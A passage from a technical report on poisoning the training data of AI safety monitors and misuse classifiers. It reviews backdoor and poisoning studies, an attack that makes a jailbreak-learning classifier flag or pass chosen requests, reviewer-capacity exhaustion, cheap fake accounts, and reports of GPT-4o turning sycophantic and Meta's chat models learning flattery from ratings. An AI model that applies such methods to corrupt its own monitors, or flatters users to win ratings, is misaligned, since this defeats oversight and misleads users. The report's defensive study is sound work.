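In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, the larger models also had more clean data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, separated model size from the amount of clean data by fine-tuning 24 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the same 5,000 examples. Between 25 and 100 of the examples (0.5% to 2%) were harmful.

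Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score rose during fine-tuning. For a model with ten times as many parameters, the rise was about 0.15 greater when the poisoned examples trained the model to answer harmful requests, and about 0.09 greater when they trained it to show a political bias. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the difference was only about 0.06 and was not statistically significant. Among Google's Gemma-2 models, the larger versions learned less. With Gemma-2 excluded, the trend after five rounds of training was statistically significant for all three kinds of poison.

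Most of the OpenAI models tested did not learn the insecure-code backdoor, even with 100 poisoned examples. GPT-4o mini was the exception and learned it to a moderate degree. So the 50 to 90 examples that made GPT-3.5 Turbo change language are not enough to cause every kind of fault.

Many monitors are small because they have to check every conversation with little compute. Sangfor's guardrail, with 1.7 billion parameters, is near the bottom of the range of model sizes that Bowen and colleagues studied, where models tended to learn less from poisoned data. This advantage is modest, and a developer could lose it by building the next version on a larger model.

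### Does later clean training remove the fault?

Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their backdoors, but the amount of training needed varied widely. When they continued the general training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples after poisoning reduced the attack's success to almost zero. Examples that directly corrected the fault worked much faster. With 100 or more such examples, the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia.

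The researchers knew which behaviour to correct, but a developer who has not discovered a backdoor does not. The order of training also matters. In the Llama experiments, every poisoned training set contained as many correctly refused harmful requests as poisoned examples, yet the backdoor still took hold when the two were mixed. Correct examples added after the poison can overwrite a fault, but the same number mixed in with it may not prevent the fault.

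This affects how developers should update a monitor. Continuing to train the existing monitor on new, clean conversations may gradually weaken a backdoor. Sangfor's system trains each version from scratch and reuses the examples from every earlier round, so it would not get this benefit until someone deleted the poisoned examples.

More recent work shows that some faults survive long training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts at a task.

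At 0.1% poisoning, one kind of trigger still worked on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model after all the clean training, while another kind worked on only 10.5%. The first kind worked on 51.9% of tasks in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest, so the fault persisted more in larger models. Standard benchmarks of general ability did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

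Much smaller amounts of poison were far less effective: with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the less effective kind of trigger worked on 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20% for a matching model at the full 0.1%. The exact figures are unreliable, because the 1.4% comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored 0.8%. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, and it had only a slight effect on the finished agent. An attacker whose fault has to survive several later stages of training evidently needs more than 250 documents.

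The two studies probably reached different conclusions because their clean data taught different things. Souly and colleagues' most effective clean examples directly contradicted the fault, while Hu and colleagues' data taught agents general skills and safe conduct. Neither study trained a safety monitor, but their results suggest that a monitor could inherit a fault from the language model it is built on. When the poison is in user logs, however, the monitor usually gets no later training on clean data that might remove the fault.

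### An attack on a classifier that learns from jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about user-supplied data. They copied a pipeline called Rapid Response, which updates misuse classifiers soon after a new jailbreak appears by training them on variants of it that a language model writes. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this framework in the safeguards for its more capable models.

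The classifier was Llama Guard 4, an open model from Meta with 12 billion parameters. Its training set contained 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat and 3,000 synthetic jailbreaks. The attacker's 18 poisoned items supplied about 1% of these 6,000 examples, or about 2% of the examples labeled harmful. The researchers trained each classifier until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out attacks of every type, so a developer who tested only for known jailbreaks would have seen nothing wrong.

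The table shows how often the poisoned classifiers flagged harmless requests. The first three rows are for 1% poisoning and the last is for 5%.

| Target of the attack | Targeted requests wrongly flagged | Other requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One of five question formats | 91–100% | 0–23% |
| One of five academic subjects | 47–98%, average 77.8% | 4.7% on average |
| Questions that name a chosen chatbot | 95–98% | under 20% for rival chatbots |
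| Ordinary requests in general | 39–50% | none, as all requests were targets |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of the questions in the format and subject tests, and between 0.8% and 3.2% of ordinary requests. The format attacks also worked on questions from a different, harder exam, where the poisoned classifiers flagged 85 to 100% of questions in the targeted format. The subject attacks blocked 98% of professional law questions, the highest rate for any subject, and 47% of high-school biology questions, the lowest. The attack on econometrics also made the classifier flag questions in related subjects.

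A developer might notice such side effects. If a monitor normally refuses 0.1% of conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers were set to do, a false positive rate of 4.7% on untargeted subjects would be easy to notice. But those tests used exam questions, which are a small part of real traffic. In another experiment, where the attacker targeted a set of programming tasks, the classifier flagged every one of them and none of the ordinary WildChat requests. The total number of alarms would therefore have depended on how often users submitted such tasks.

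The attack on ordinary requests did far more damage than Kearns and Li's theorem makes unavoidable. At 5% poisoning, the classifier wrongly flagged 39 to 50% of harmless requests in four collections, and the paper's summary mentions a peak of 88% on broad traffic at 1% poisoning. The theorem describes the best a learner could do against an adversary, and standard fine-tuning can do much worse. Broad damage requires a larger poisoned share in theory, but this gives little protection to a developer who uses ordinary methods.

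In further experiments, a 1% poisoning rate made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests that had a feature the attacker chose.

The main experiments used only one size of training set, so they do not show whether 18 poisoned examples would be enough in a larger one. The number needed might rise slowly or not at all if the poison uses a format that honest users rarely choose, but if it covers common subjects, honest examples would probably dilute it.

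### The defences tested against this attack

Huang and colleagues first tried using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap language model, to screen each submitted jailbreak before the pipeline wrote variants of it. The screen missed 10.3% of the poisoned items and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse against some versions of the attack, missing 24.1% of poisoned items in the hardest case.

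Screening of this quality makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. To get 18 items past a screen that misses 10.3%, an attacker would have to submit about 175, and the developer would catch about 157 of them. In the case that is hardest for the screen, 75 submissions would be enough. The rejected items may be as useful to the developer as the screening itself, because a sudden run of them would alert the developer to an attack. An attacker who could test submissions against a similar screen beforehand would need fewer attempts.

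The researchers also tried removing only the malicious part of each item the screen had caught, so that the rest could be kept. In 35% of these cases nothing was left, and in 56% traces of the attack remained. Discarding the whole item is simpler and safer. If the error rates held in practice, the developer would lose about one genuine jailbreak in 26, and many of the lost jailbreaks would have near-copies elsewhere in the log.

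The second defence used Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model built to resist planted instructions, as the generating model. It cut false alarms on legal questions from 98% to zero, but the test covered only one subject and an attack that did not adapt to the new model. Huang and colleagues cite other work in which adaptive attacks got past SecAlign and several detectors, so the result does not establish that the defence would hold against other attacks.

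These results also show that the figure of 18 depends on the generating model, since versions of the attack that did not plant instructions for it were less successful. A developer could use a model that only paraphrases, which might be harder to hijack, but the researchers expect it to write less useful variants. The classifier would then learn new jailbreaks more slowly, and the system exists to help it learn them quickly.

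### Why an insider needs fewer examples

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that an insider who controlled the labels could plant a backdoor in a misuse classifier with about 32 mislabelled examples. That number was enough at each of three training-set sizes, roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000.

This supports the idea of a near-constant count for classifiers, but 32 is not the number of conversations a user would have to submit. An insider can place every example directly in the training set and label it "harmless". The developer chooses which user conversations to include, and competent reviewers would label the same examples "harmful".

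A user who relies on reviewers' mistakes to plant a backdoor would probably fail, even after matching the insider's count of 32 mislabelled examples. Suppose the developer selects 1% of the user's submissions and reviewers wrongly label 5% of those "harmless". The user would need 64,000 submissions to get 32 mislabelled examples into the training set. But 640 submissions would be selected in total, and the other 608 would be labelled correctly. If all 640 contained the trigger, the training set would contain 19 examples that link it to harm for every one that links it to harmlessness.

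Poisoning is easier for the user if the labelling errors follow a pattern. An LLM judge that always misjudges one kind of text would give most of the user's examples the same wrong label, and few correctly labelled examples would enter the training data to counteract them. A developer can check for such patterns by having people review a sample of the judge's "harmless" verdicts, especially on groups of similar conversations.

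As a different precaution against insiders, Bowers and colleagues suggest that companies restrict which employees can access a classifier's fine-tuning data. Changing 32 of 33,000 labels affects about one example in a thousand, so a reviewer who checked 100 examples at random would have only about a 9% chance of seeing any of the changed ones.

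## Can user feedback and a monitor's own decisions corrupt its next version?

Two feedback loops connect a deployed monitor to the training data of its successor. In the first, the developer uses users' ratings and reports as labels. In the second, reviewers read only the conversations that the current monitor flags, so its decisions determine which examples the next version can learn from. Both loops can distort the next version even if no attacker exploits them, though an attacker can.

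### Planting content through ratings

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the trained model chose the planted content in two-option questions, and how often that content appeared in answers the model wrote itself.

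| Planted content | Chosen before training | Chosen after training | In the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about things that do not exist | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the method | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Code with a security flaw | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the test would not have revealed the attack. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to counteract the poisoned ones.

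The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a falsehood in its own words. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, only 16% of the answers contained the planted content. The training method also mattered. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the reported effect was only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that misleading a model trained on stored preferences may take many poisoned ones, and adds that the effect of a preference on the trained model is hard to predict.

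None of these experiments trained a monitor. A monitor might be among the easier models to corrupt, because choosing between two verdicts is closer to answering the two-option questions than to writing an answer. Ratings could corrupt it only if the developer used them as labels. This is most tempting for hallucination detectors, because collecting thumbs-down ratings takes far less work than checking facts.

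### Honest ratings can mislead too

In April 2025, OpenAI had a problem with ratings that involved no attacker. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

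The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others used in training. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

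OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. The company had no test for sycophancy, and the model did well on its other automatic tests. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and measured their reactions, partly through ratings. Ratings therefore helped both train and approve the model, so a bias in them could pass through both stages. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

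Meta had similar trouble with its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict whether a user will give a reply a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when replies contained thanks and good wishes, so the models learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to reward a final answer but not the clarifying question that had made it possible. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between kinds of request that a model could predict ratings well from the kind of request alone, without assessing the quality of the reply.

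For the twelfth version of Meta's model, a reward model scored the new replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, yet users engaged with the product less. Meta now uses predicted ratings only to help rank candidate replies for training, and does not optimise for them directly. It also treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

A hallucination detector could learn the same shortcuts. If users gave more thumbs-down ratings to answers about tax than to answers about cooking, a detector trained on those ratings might flag tax advice whether or not it was correct. Misuse monitors have a different problem because user reports about them are one-sided. Users have a reason to complain when the monitor blocks a harmless request, but when it misses an attack, usually only the attacker sees the result and has no reason to report it. A developer who adjusted a misuse monitor in response to user reports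 would therefore tend to make it more lenient over time.

### LiSA: a guardrail that learns from reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail designed to learn from reports that may be wrong. A language model, which the developers never retrain, decides whether to allow or refuse an AI agent's action, such as sharing a client's details with a colleague. A stronger model turns each day's reports of mistakes into broad written policies, for example that people in confidential professions may share public information. When a new case resembles a policy, LiSA can add that policy to the guardrail's instructions.

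LiSA first checks how much evidence supports the policy. Let s be the number of reports that support it, c the number that contradict it, and θ the unknown probability that it gives the right verdict on a new case. LiSA starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. After the reports, the distribution of θ is

θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA's confidence in the policy is the 5% point of this distribution, a value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. By default, LiSA uses a policy only if this lower bound is at least 0.55. With no contradicting reports, the bound has a simple form:

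confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Confidence | Used at a threshold of 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.224 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.607 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.479 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.571 | Yes |

A policy with one supporting report and no contradicting ones has a perfect record, and so does a policy with 50. The lower bound is higher for the policy with 50, because a perfect record based on one report could easily be luck.

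Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks of privacy decisions and harmful agent tasks. They simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, and sent LiSA a report for each case that the guardrail got wrong. In some runs, they flipped each reported label with 20% probability. The table gives the final F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, on separate test cases.

| Version | Correct reports | 20% of reports flipped |
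|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| LiSA without the confidence check | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA, checking only the share of supporting reports | Not reported | 0.883 |
| LiSA with the lower bound | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The confidence check made almost no difference when all reports were correct. When 20% of them were flipped, LiSA kept about two-thirds of its improvement over the unadapted guardrail with the check, and only a quarter without it.

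### What random errors do not test

Kim and colleagues flipped each label independently, whereas an attacker would coordinate false reports. If each report independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, five particular reports are all wrong only once in 3,125 cases. But one person with five accounts can submit five matching false reports, which the formula treats as five separate pieces of evidence. The researchers acknowledge that reports in real use may be correlated or systematically wrong.

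The simulation also contained no complaints about correct decisions, which an attacker would be more likely to submit. Spammers, for example, reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam". LiSA received reports only about cases the guardrail had got wrong, and there were only two possible labels, so a flipped report repeated the guardrail's mistake.

Two details of LiSA's design could help an attacker. LiSA groups all of a day's reports together, and it measures a new policy's initial support by counting every report in the group with the label the policy recommends, even reports on other subjects. On a day with 15 reports in favour of allowing an action and five in favour of refusing one, every new policy that recommended allowing would pass the threshold, including one based on a single report. LiSA also writes narrower local rules where similar cases have received opposite labels,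 and these rules skip the confidence check. One false report about a case similar to an honestly reported one could be enough to create such a rule. However, the guardrail receives the number of reports that support and contradict each rule, so it may give little weight to a poorly supported one.

Honest reports can undo some poisoning attacks. A policy supported by five false reports falls below the threshold as soon as one report contradicts it. Honest reports should work fairly well against a policy that blocks harmless requests, since the people it blocks will complain. They offer little protection against a policy that lets attacks through, because honest users rarely see those attacks.

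Raising the threshold makes an attack harder. A policy needs 13 uncontradicted reports at a threshold of 0.8 and 28 at 0.9. But honest users would need just as many reports to correct a mistake, which could take months for a rare problem. Counting reports from related accounts as one would be more precise than raising the threshold, if the developer can tell which accounts are related.

### When the monitor chooses what reviewers see

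Even if a developer ignores user reports, a monitor can create a feedback loop when its scores determine which examples reviewers label for training. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual arrangement on social platforms. A classifier removes posts with high scores, keeps posts with low scores and sends the uncertain ones to reviewers, whose labels train the classifier. Reviewers cannot read everything. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

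Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases receive a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, known as verification bias. If doctors follow an initial test with a definitive one for only some patients, the results can be misleading about the initial test's accuracy.

For example, suppose that two kinds of misuse are equally common and that reviewers read only what the monitor flags.

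| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the monitor catches | 80% | 40% |
| New labelled examples | 800 | 400 |
| Share of new examples | 67% | 33% |
| Missed, and never reviewed | 200 | 600 |

The second kind makes up half of the misuse but only a third of the new examples. The monitor already recognised the 400 examples, so training on them does little to help the next version detect the 600 it missed. Reviewers find no misses in this arrangement, although the monitor misses 40% of all misuse.

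The imbalance does not have to grow. The gap will shrink if 400 new examples raise the catch rate for the second kind more than 800 raise it for the first. Markov and colleagues found that selective review made their classifiers better. Three rounds of training on about 2,000 selected items each led to greater improvement in every category than three rounds on the same number of random items. But their selection was not limited to flagged items.

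### Can the imbalance run away?

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a case in which the imbalance does grow. It models police patrols in two districts as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour, which makes them more likely to return.

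Suppose patrols discover a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other. A fair allocation would send 52% of patrols to the second district, but the urn model eventually sends all of them there. If the two rates are equal, the allocation settles at a random value that depends on the initial number of balls of each colour, so the police never learn that the rates are the same.

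Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because these reports don't depend on where the police go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the second district 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more between the districts. A misuse monitor has less of this protection, since few people report the attacks it misses.

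The urn model fits a monitor best when the review team has a fixed capacity and the developer assigns the team to the kinds of misuse it has found most often. The model fits less well if reviewers read every flagged conversation, because finding more of one kind of misuse then doesn't take their attention away from the others.

An attacker could exploit reviewers' limited capacity without adding any wrong labels to the training data. In the example above, suppose reviewers can read 1,200 alarms, and the attacker submits enough obvious misuse of the first kind to raise another 3,600. If reviewers choose at random from all 4,800 alarms, they will read about 100 examples of the second kind instead of 400. They would label these correctly, but the next monitor would learn much less about the second kind.

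### Retraining can settle on a bad monitor

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of models that change the data they later learn from. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. A developer who retrains repeatedly chooses each new version to fit the data that the last one produced:

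θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data collected while it is in use gives the same model again. A stable model can still be a bad one. In an extreme case, a monitor never flags one kind of misuse, and reviewers see only the items it flags. The reviewed data would then show no missed cases of that misuse for as long as the developer used the monitor, so retraining would give the developer no reason to change it.

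Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Attackers can cause a large change in the data, though, if a slight change in the monitor opens a gap and many of them exploit it at once. Retraining may then never converge, and the developer will keep closing one gap as attackers find another.

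### Reviewing some of what the monitor passes

The standard correction is to review a random sample of the unflagged conversations and give each one a weight that compensates for its low chance of selection:

weight = 1 / probability of selection

This is called Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Suppose the 800 missed conversations in the example are among a million that the monitor did not flag. Reviewers read 1% of the million, or 10,000 conversations, and on average find two of the first kind and six of the second. Each of these counts as 100 conversations, while a flagged conversation counts as one because reviewers were certain to read it.

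| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples, weight 1 | 800 | 400 |
| Found in the random sample, on average | 2 | 6 |
| Weighted value of those finds | 200 | 600 |
| Corrected total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The correction restores the true balance between the two kinds on average. The developer can still choose how much harmless text to include in the training set. Ensign and colleagues corrected their urn model equivalently, by discarding most of the records from the district that the police visited more often. Discarding records would be wasteful for a monitor, because examples of misuse are hard to find.

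Weighting works only if every conversation has some chance of selection. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses AI systems that filter their own training data this way, notes that a low score may otherwise never be corrected. A developer who sets the selection probabilities knows them exactly, but if reviewers read the highest-scored items first and stop when they run out of time, the developer has to estimate what they missed. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) suggests calculating the violation rate within each score band and weighting each band by its share of traffic. This removes the bias if the items reviewers read are no more likely to be violations than the items with the same score that they skip.

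### What the correction costs

Reviewers in the example read 10,000 conversations to find eight harmful ones, which takes about 167 hours at a minute per conversation. The corrected total for the second kind would still typically be off by about 240 in either direction, and the sample would have a 13% chance of containing no examples of the first kind. According to a passage from the Google post on Curated SQL, an estimate needs roughly 100 positive examples to be accurate to within 20%. Finding 100 missed conversations of the first kind would take about 500,000 reviews, which is half of the unflagged traffic.

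OpenAI's data also show that finding undesired content takes far more reviewing when items are sampled at random. Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly chosen items and about 40% of items picked using their selection methods. Hateful threats are much rarer, and finding 100 examples at random would take more than 300,000 reviews.

Reviewers can find more examples by sampling high-scoring conversations more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for the unequal sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily measurement system that uses this kind of sampling. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 150 of the missed examples of the first kind and 300 of the second. If reviewers read 4,000 of these and 6,000 of the other 980,000, they would find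 about 92 harmful conversations instead of eight for the same amount of work. But the estimate for the second kind would still be off by about 220, because half of its missed examples have low scores and reviewers would find only one or two of those. This method supplies many more training examples but reveals little more about the misuse the monitor fails to recognise.

An LLM judge could read the random sample first. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, people would need to check only about 108 flagged conversations instead of all 10,000. They could not skip this check, because 100 false alarms with a weight of 100 each would count as 10,000 harmful conversations. The judge would also miss some misuse, and if it had the same weaknesses as the monitor, the sample would not reveal the cases it was meant to find.

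Developers can also limit how much review capacity they use for learning. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate queue for posts whose labels would be especially useful to the classifier. Reviewers give this queue priority, but it never holds more than one post, so it cannot crowd out their other work. The queue targets posts the classifier is uncertain about, so it complements a random sample but would not find misuse that the classifier confidently passes.

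Weighting also removes the advantage that selective review gives poisoners, because items more likely to be selected get proportionally lower weights. An attacker's average influence then depends only on how much they submit. However, a single mislabelled item from the random sample counts as 100 wrong examples. A developer can limit this damage by capping the weights, but the monitor's blind spots will then remain partly underrepresented in the training data.

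## Can tracing and limiting data sources keep poison out?

A developer who knows where each log entry came from can limit how much any one source contributes and remove all entries from a source found to be malicious. This works even when the poisoned examples have correct labels and look ordinary to a reviewer. These measures make poisoning more expensive and easier to undo, but a determined attacker can still get poisoned data in because fake accounts are cheap.

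### What should a provenance record contain?

A provenance record has to cover both the source of a conversation and what the developer did with it afterwards.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Account, its age and its organisation | Caps on each source, weighting by history |
| Payment method, phone number, device and network address | Linking accounts that one person controls |
| Time and channel (app, API, rating or report) | Delays before use, and noticing bursts of activity |
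| Reason for selection and its probability | Correcting for uneven sampling |
| Label, labeller and instructions | Tracing wrong labels to a reviewer or LLM judge |
| Original entry behind each rewritten or synthetic example | Finding everything made from a bad entry |
| Training runs that used the example | Finding the monitors that learned from it |

*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends a cryptographically signed database that staff can add to but not overwrite. Anyone who corrects an example signs the new version. If the database fails its signature check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for unauthorised changes.

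Signatures help most against insiders. The insider in Bowers and colleagues' study needed only about 32 mislabelled examples, and a signed history would show who had labelled them. But an outsider's poisoned conversation is a genuine, unaltered log entry, so its signatures would be valid. Against outsiders, the developer has to rely on what the record shows about accounts.

### Caps per account

If a developer caps each account at k training examples, an attacker who needs n poisoned examples needs at least n/k accounts whose submissions pass selection. With a cap of five, 250 poisoned examples require at least 50 accounts. A stricter cap also means the developer needs more honest accounts to fill the training set.

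| Examples allowed per account | Accounts needed for 250 poisoned examples | Accounts needed to fill a set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 250 | 100,000 |

The attacker needs the same total number of submissions with or without the cap. If the developer selects 1% of submissions, the attacker has to send about 25,000, or 500 from each of the 50 accounts. At 100 submissions a day per account, this takes five days, compared with 250 days for a single account. An attacker in a hurry would use many accounts even without a cap, so the cap mainly stops an individual who has only one account and is willing to wait.

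A cap on how many training examples can come from one account has to count the synthetic examples the developer generates as well as the ones it selects. Sangfor's system can keep 65 to 95 synthetic conversations for each accepted example, so five accepted examples from one account could lead to more than 300. For business customers, the cap should apply to the whole organisation, since one contract can cover thousands of employees' accounts.

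A cap would also reduce harmless duplication. In WildChat, 211 users submitted the same jailbreak a total of 3,903 times. With a cap of five per user, at most 1,055 of those copies could enter the training set.

### What do fake and stolen accounts cost?

Many services require a phone number to open an account, and vendors sell temporary use of a number to receive the single verification text. Researchers tracked these prices on more than 500 platforms for a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Stolen accounts cost somewhat more; *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) reports that criminals resell them for $1 to $30 each. Established social media accounts cost far more, judging by the 38,000 listings examined in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024).

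| Type of account | Price each | Price of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| New, verified with a UK number | $0.10 | $5 |
| New, verified with a US number | $0.26 | $13 |
| New, verified with a Japanese number | $4.93 | $247 |
| Stolen online account | $1–30 | $50–1,500 |
| Established Instagram account | $298 (median) | $14,900 |
| Established TikTok account | $755 (median) | $37,750 |

The prices for new accounts don't include failed attempts. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, getting 50 accounts would take about 238 attempts, which would cost $62 if the vendor charged for failures. Even then, a cap of five examples per account would add less than $100 to the cost of planting 250 examples.

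A developer can overestimate even these small costs by assuming that every account needs its own phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, model an attacker who uses each number for several accounts. If a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then g accounts cost

K · ⌈g/m⌉ + g · c

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up. Suppose a number costs $5 and works for five accounts, and other costs are $0.25 per account. Fifty accounts with separate numbers would cost $262.50, but with shared numbers they cost $62.50. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculate that estimates made per account overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They favour limiting how many accounts can share a number over making numbers more expensive, because a limit costs nothing to an honest person with one account.

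The developer could apply the cap of five training examples to each phone number instead of each account. The attacker would then need 50 numbers. But vendors can sell a verification for $0.26 because they use the same SIM card on hundreds of platforms, and a single developer cannot prevent this reuse.

Large networks of accounts already exist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026, allegedly to copy Claude's abilities. With a cap of five examples per account, that many accounts could in principle supply nearly 125,000 examples, more than the training set in the table. Developers who use caps therefore also need a way to recognise accounts that belong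 together.

### Linking accounts

If a developer has evidence that several accounts share an owner, it can apply a single cap to the whole group. Anthropic noticed that the accounts DeepSeek used had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. Moonshot was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and access route.

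Linking accounts can mistakenly group unrelated people who share a network. Everyone at a university might appear to be one source, and resellers mix their customers' traffic. This does little harm if the developer uses the links only to select training data. Two hundred students treated as one source would contribute five examples instead of up to a thousand, but none of them would lose access. A developer can therefore link accounts on weaker evidence than it would need to ban them. A small service would have to be more careful, because one large customer might supply most of its examples of some kinds of misuse.

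### Duplicates, delays and account history

Near-duplicate removal limits an attacker who sends almost the same text from many accounts. The developer groups similar conversations and keeps only a few from each group. The NSA suggests fuzzy matching, hashing or clustering for this. An attacker can have a language model reword every copy, so matching on wording will catch only careless attacks. Grouping by meaning catches more, but it also discards genuine examples of a new jailbreak, which the monitor needs to recognise the next variant. Both methods may also miss backdoor examples, which may have nothing in common except the trigger.

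Delaying the use of logs gives investigators time to ban accounts before their conversations reach the training set. An NSA guide recommends a similar delay for public datasets. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots at known times, so vandals could make edits just before one and have them included before anyone corrects them. By one estimate, they could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The guide recommends freezing edits until reviewers have checked them and randomising the order in which pages are copied.

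For a monitor, the developer might wait 30 days before training on each conversation and keep the date of the next training run secret. This would slow the response to new attacks, which Sangfor's guardrail can learn to recognise within about a day. A reasonable compromise is to let staff release a few urgent examples early after checking each one. The delay doesn't help against an attack that investigators fail to notice within the 30 days.

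Developers can also give less weight to data from new accounts than to data from accounts with a long record of ordinary use. This would rule out the cheapest accounts, but an attacker could buy older ones. In the 2024 study of social media listings, about 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020. The Instagram and TikTok prices partly reflect the accounts' followers, which would be worthless to a poisoner, so an old account with an AI service might cost much less. A stolen account is especially hard to detect because its payment details and history belong to a real customer, but the owner may notice unfamiliar conversations, or the developer may notice a sudden change in use.

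Weighting conversations by account history would also remove valuable data. People who misuse a service often lose their accounts and open new ones, so new accounts probably provide many of the examples a misuse monitor needs. It makes more sense to weight ratings and reports by account history, since the developer relies on the user's honesty for those, and to use caps for the conversations themselves.

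### Removing a bad source

A developer who discovers a malicious account has to delete its conversations from the training set, along with those from linked accounts and every synthetic example made from any of them, then train a new monitor on the remaining data. If five of the deleted conversations had each produced 80 synthetic examples, those 400 examples would stay in the training set unless the developer had recorded where they came from.

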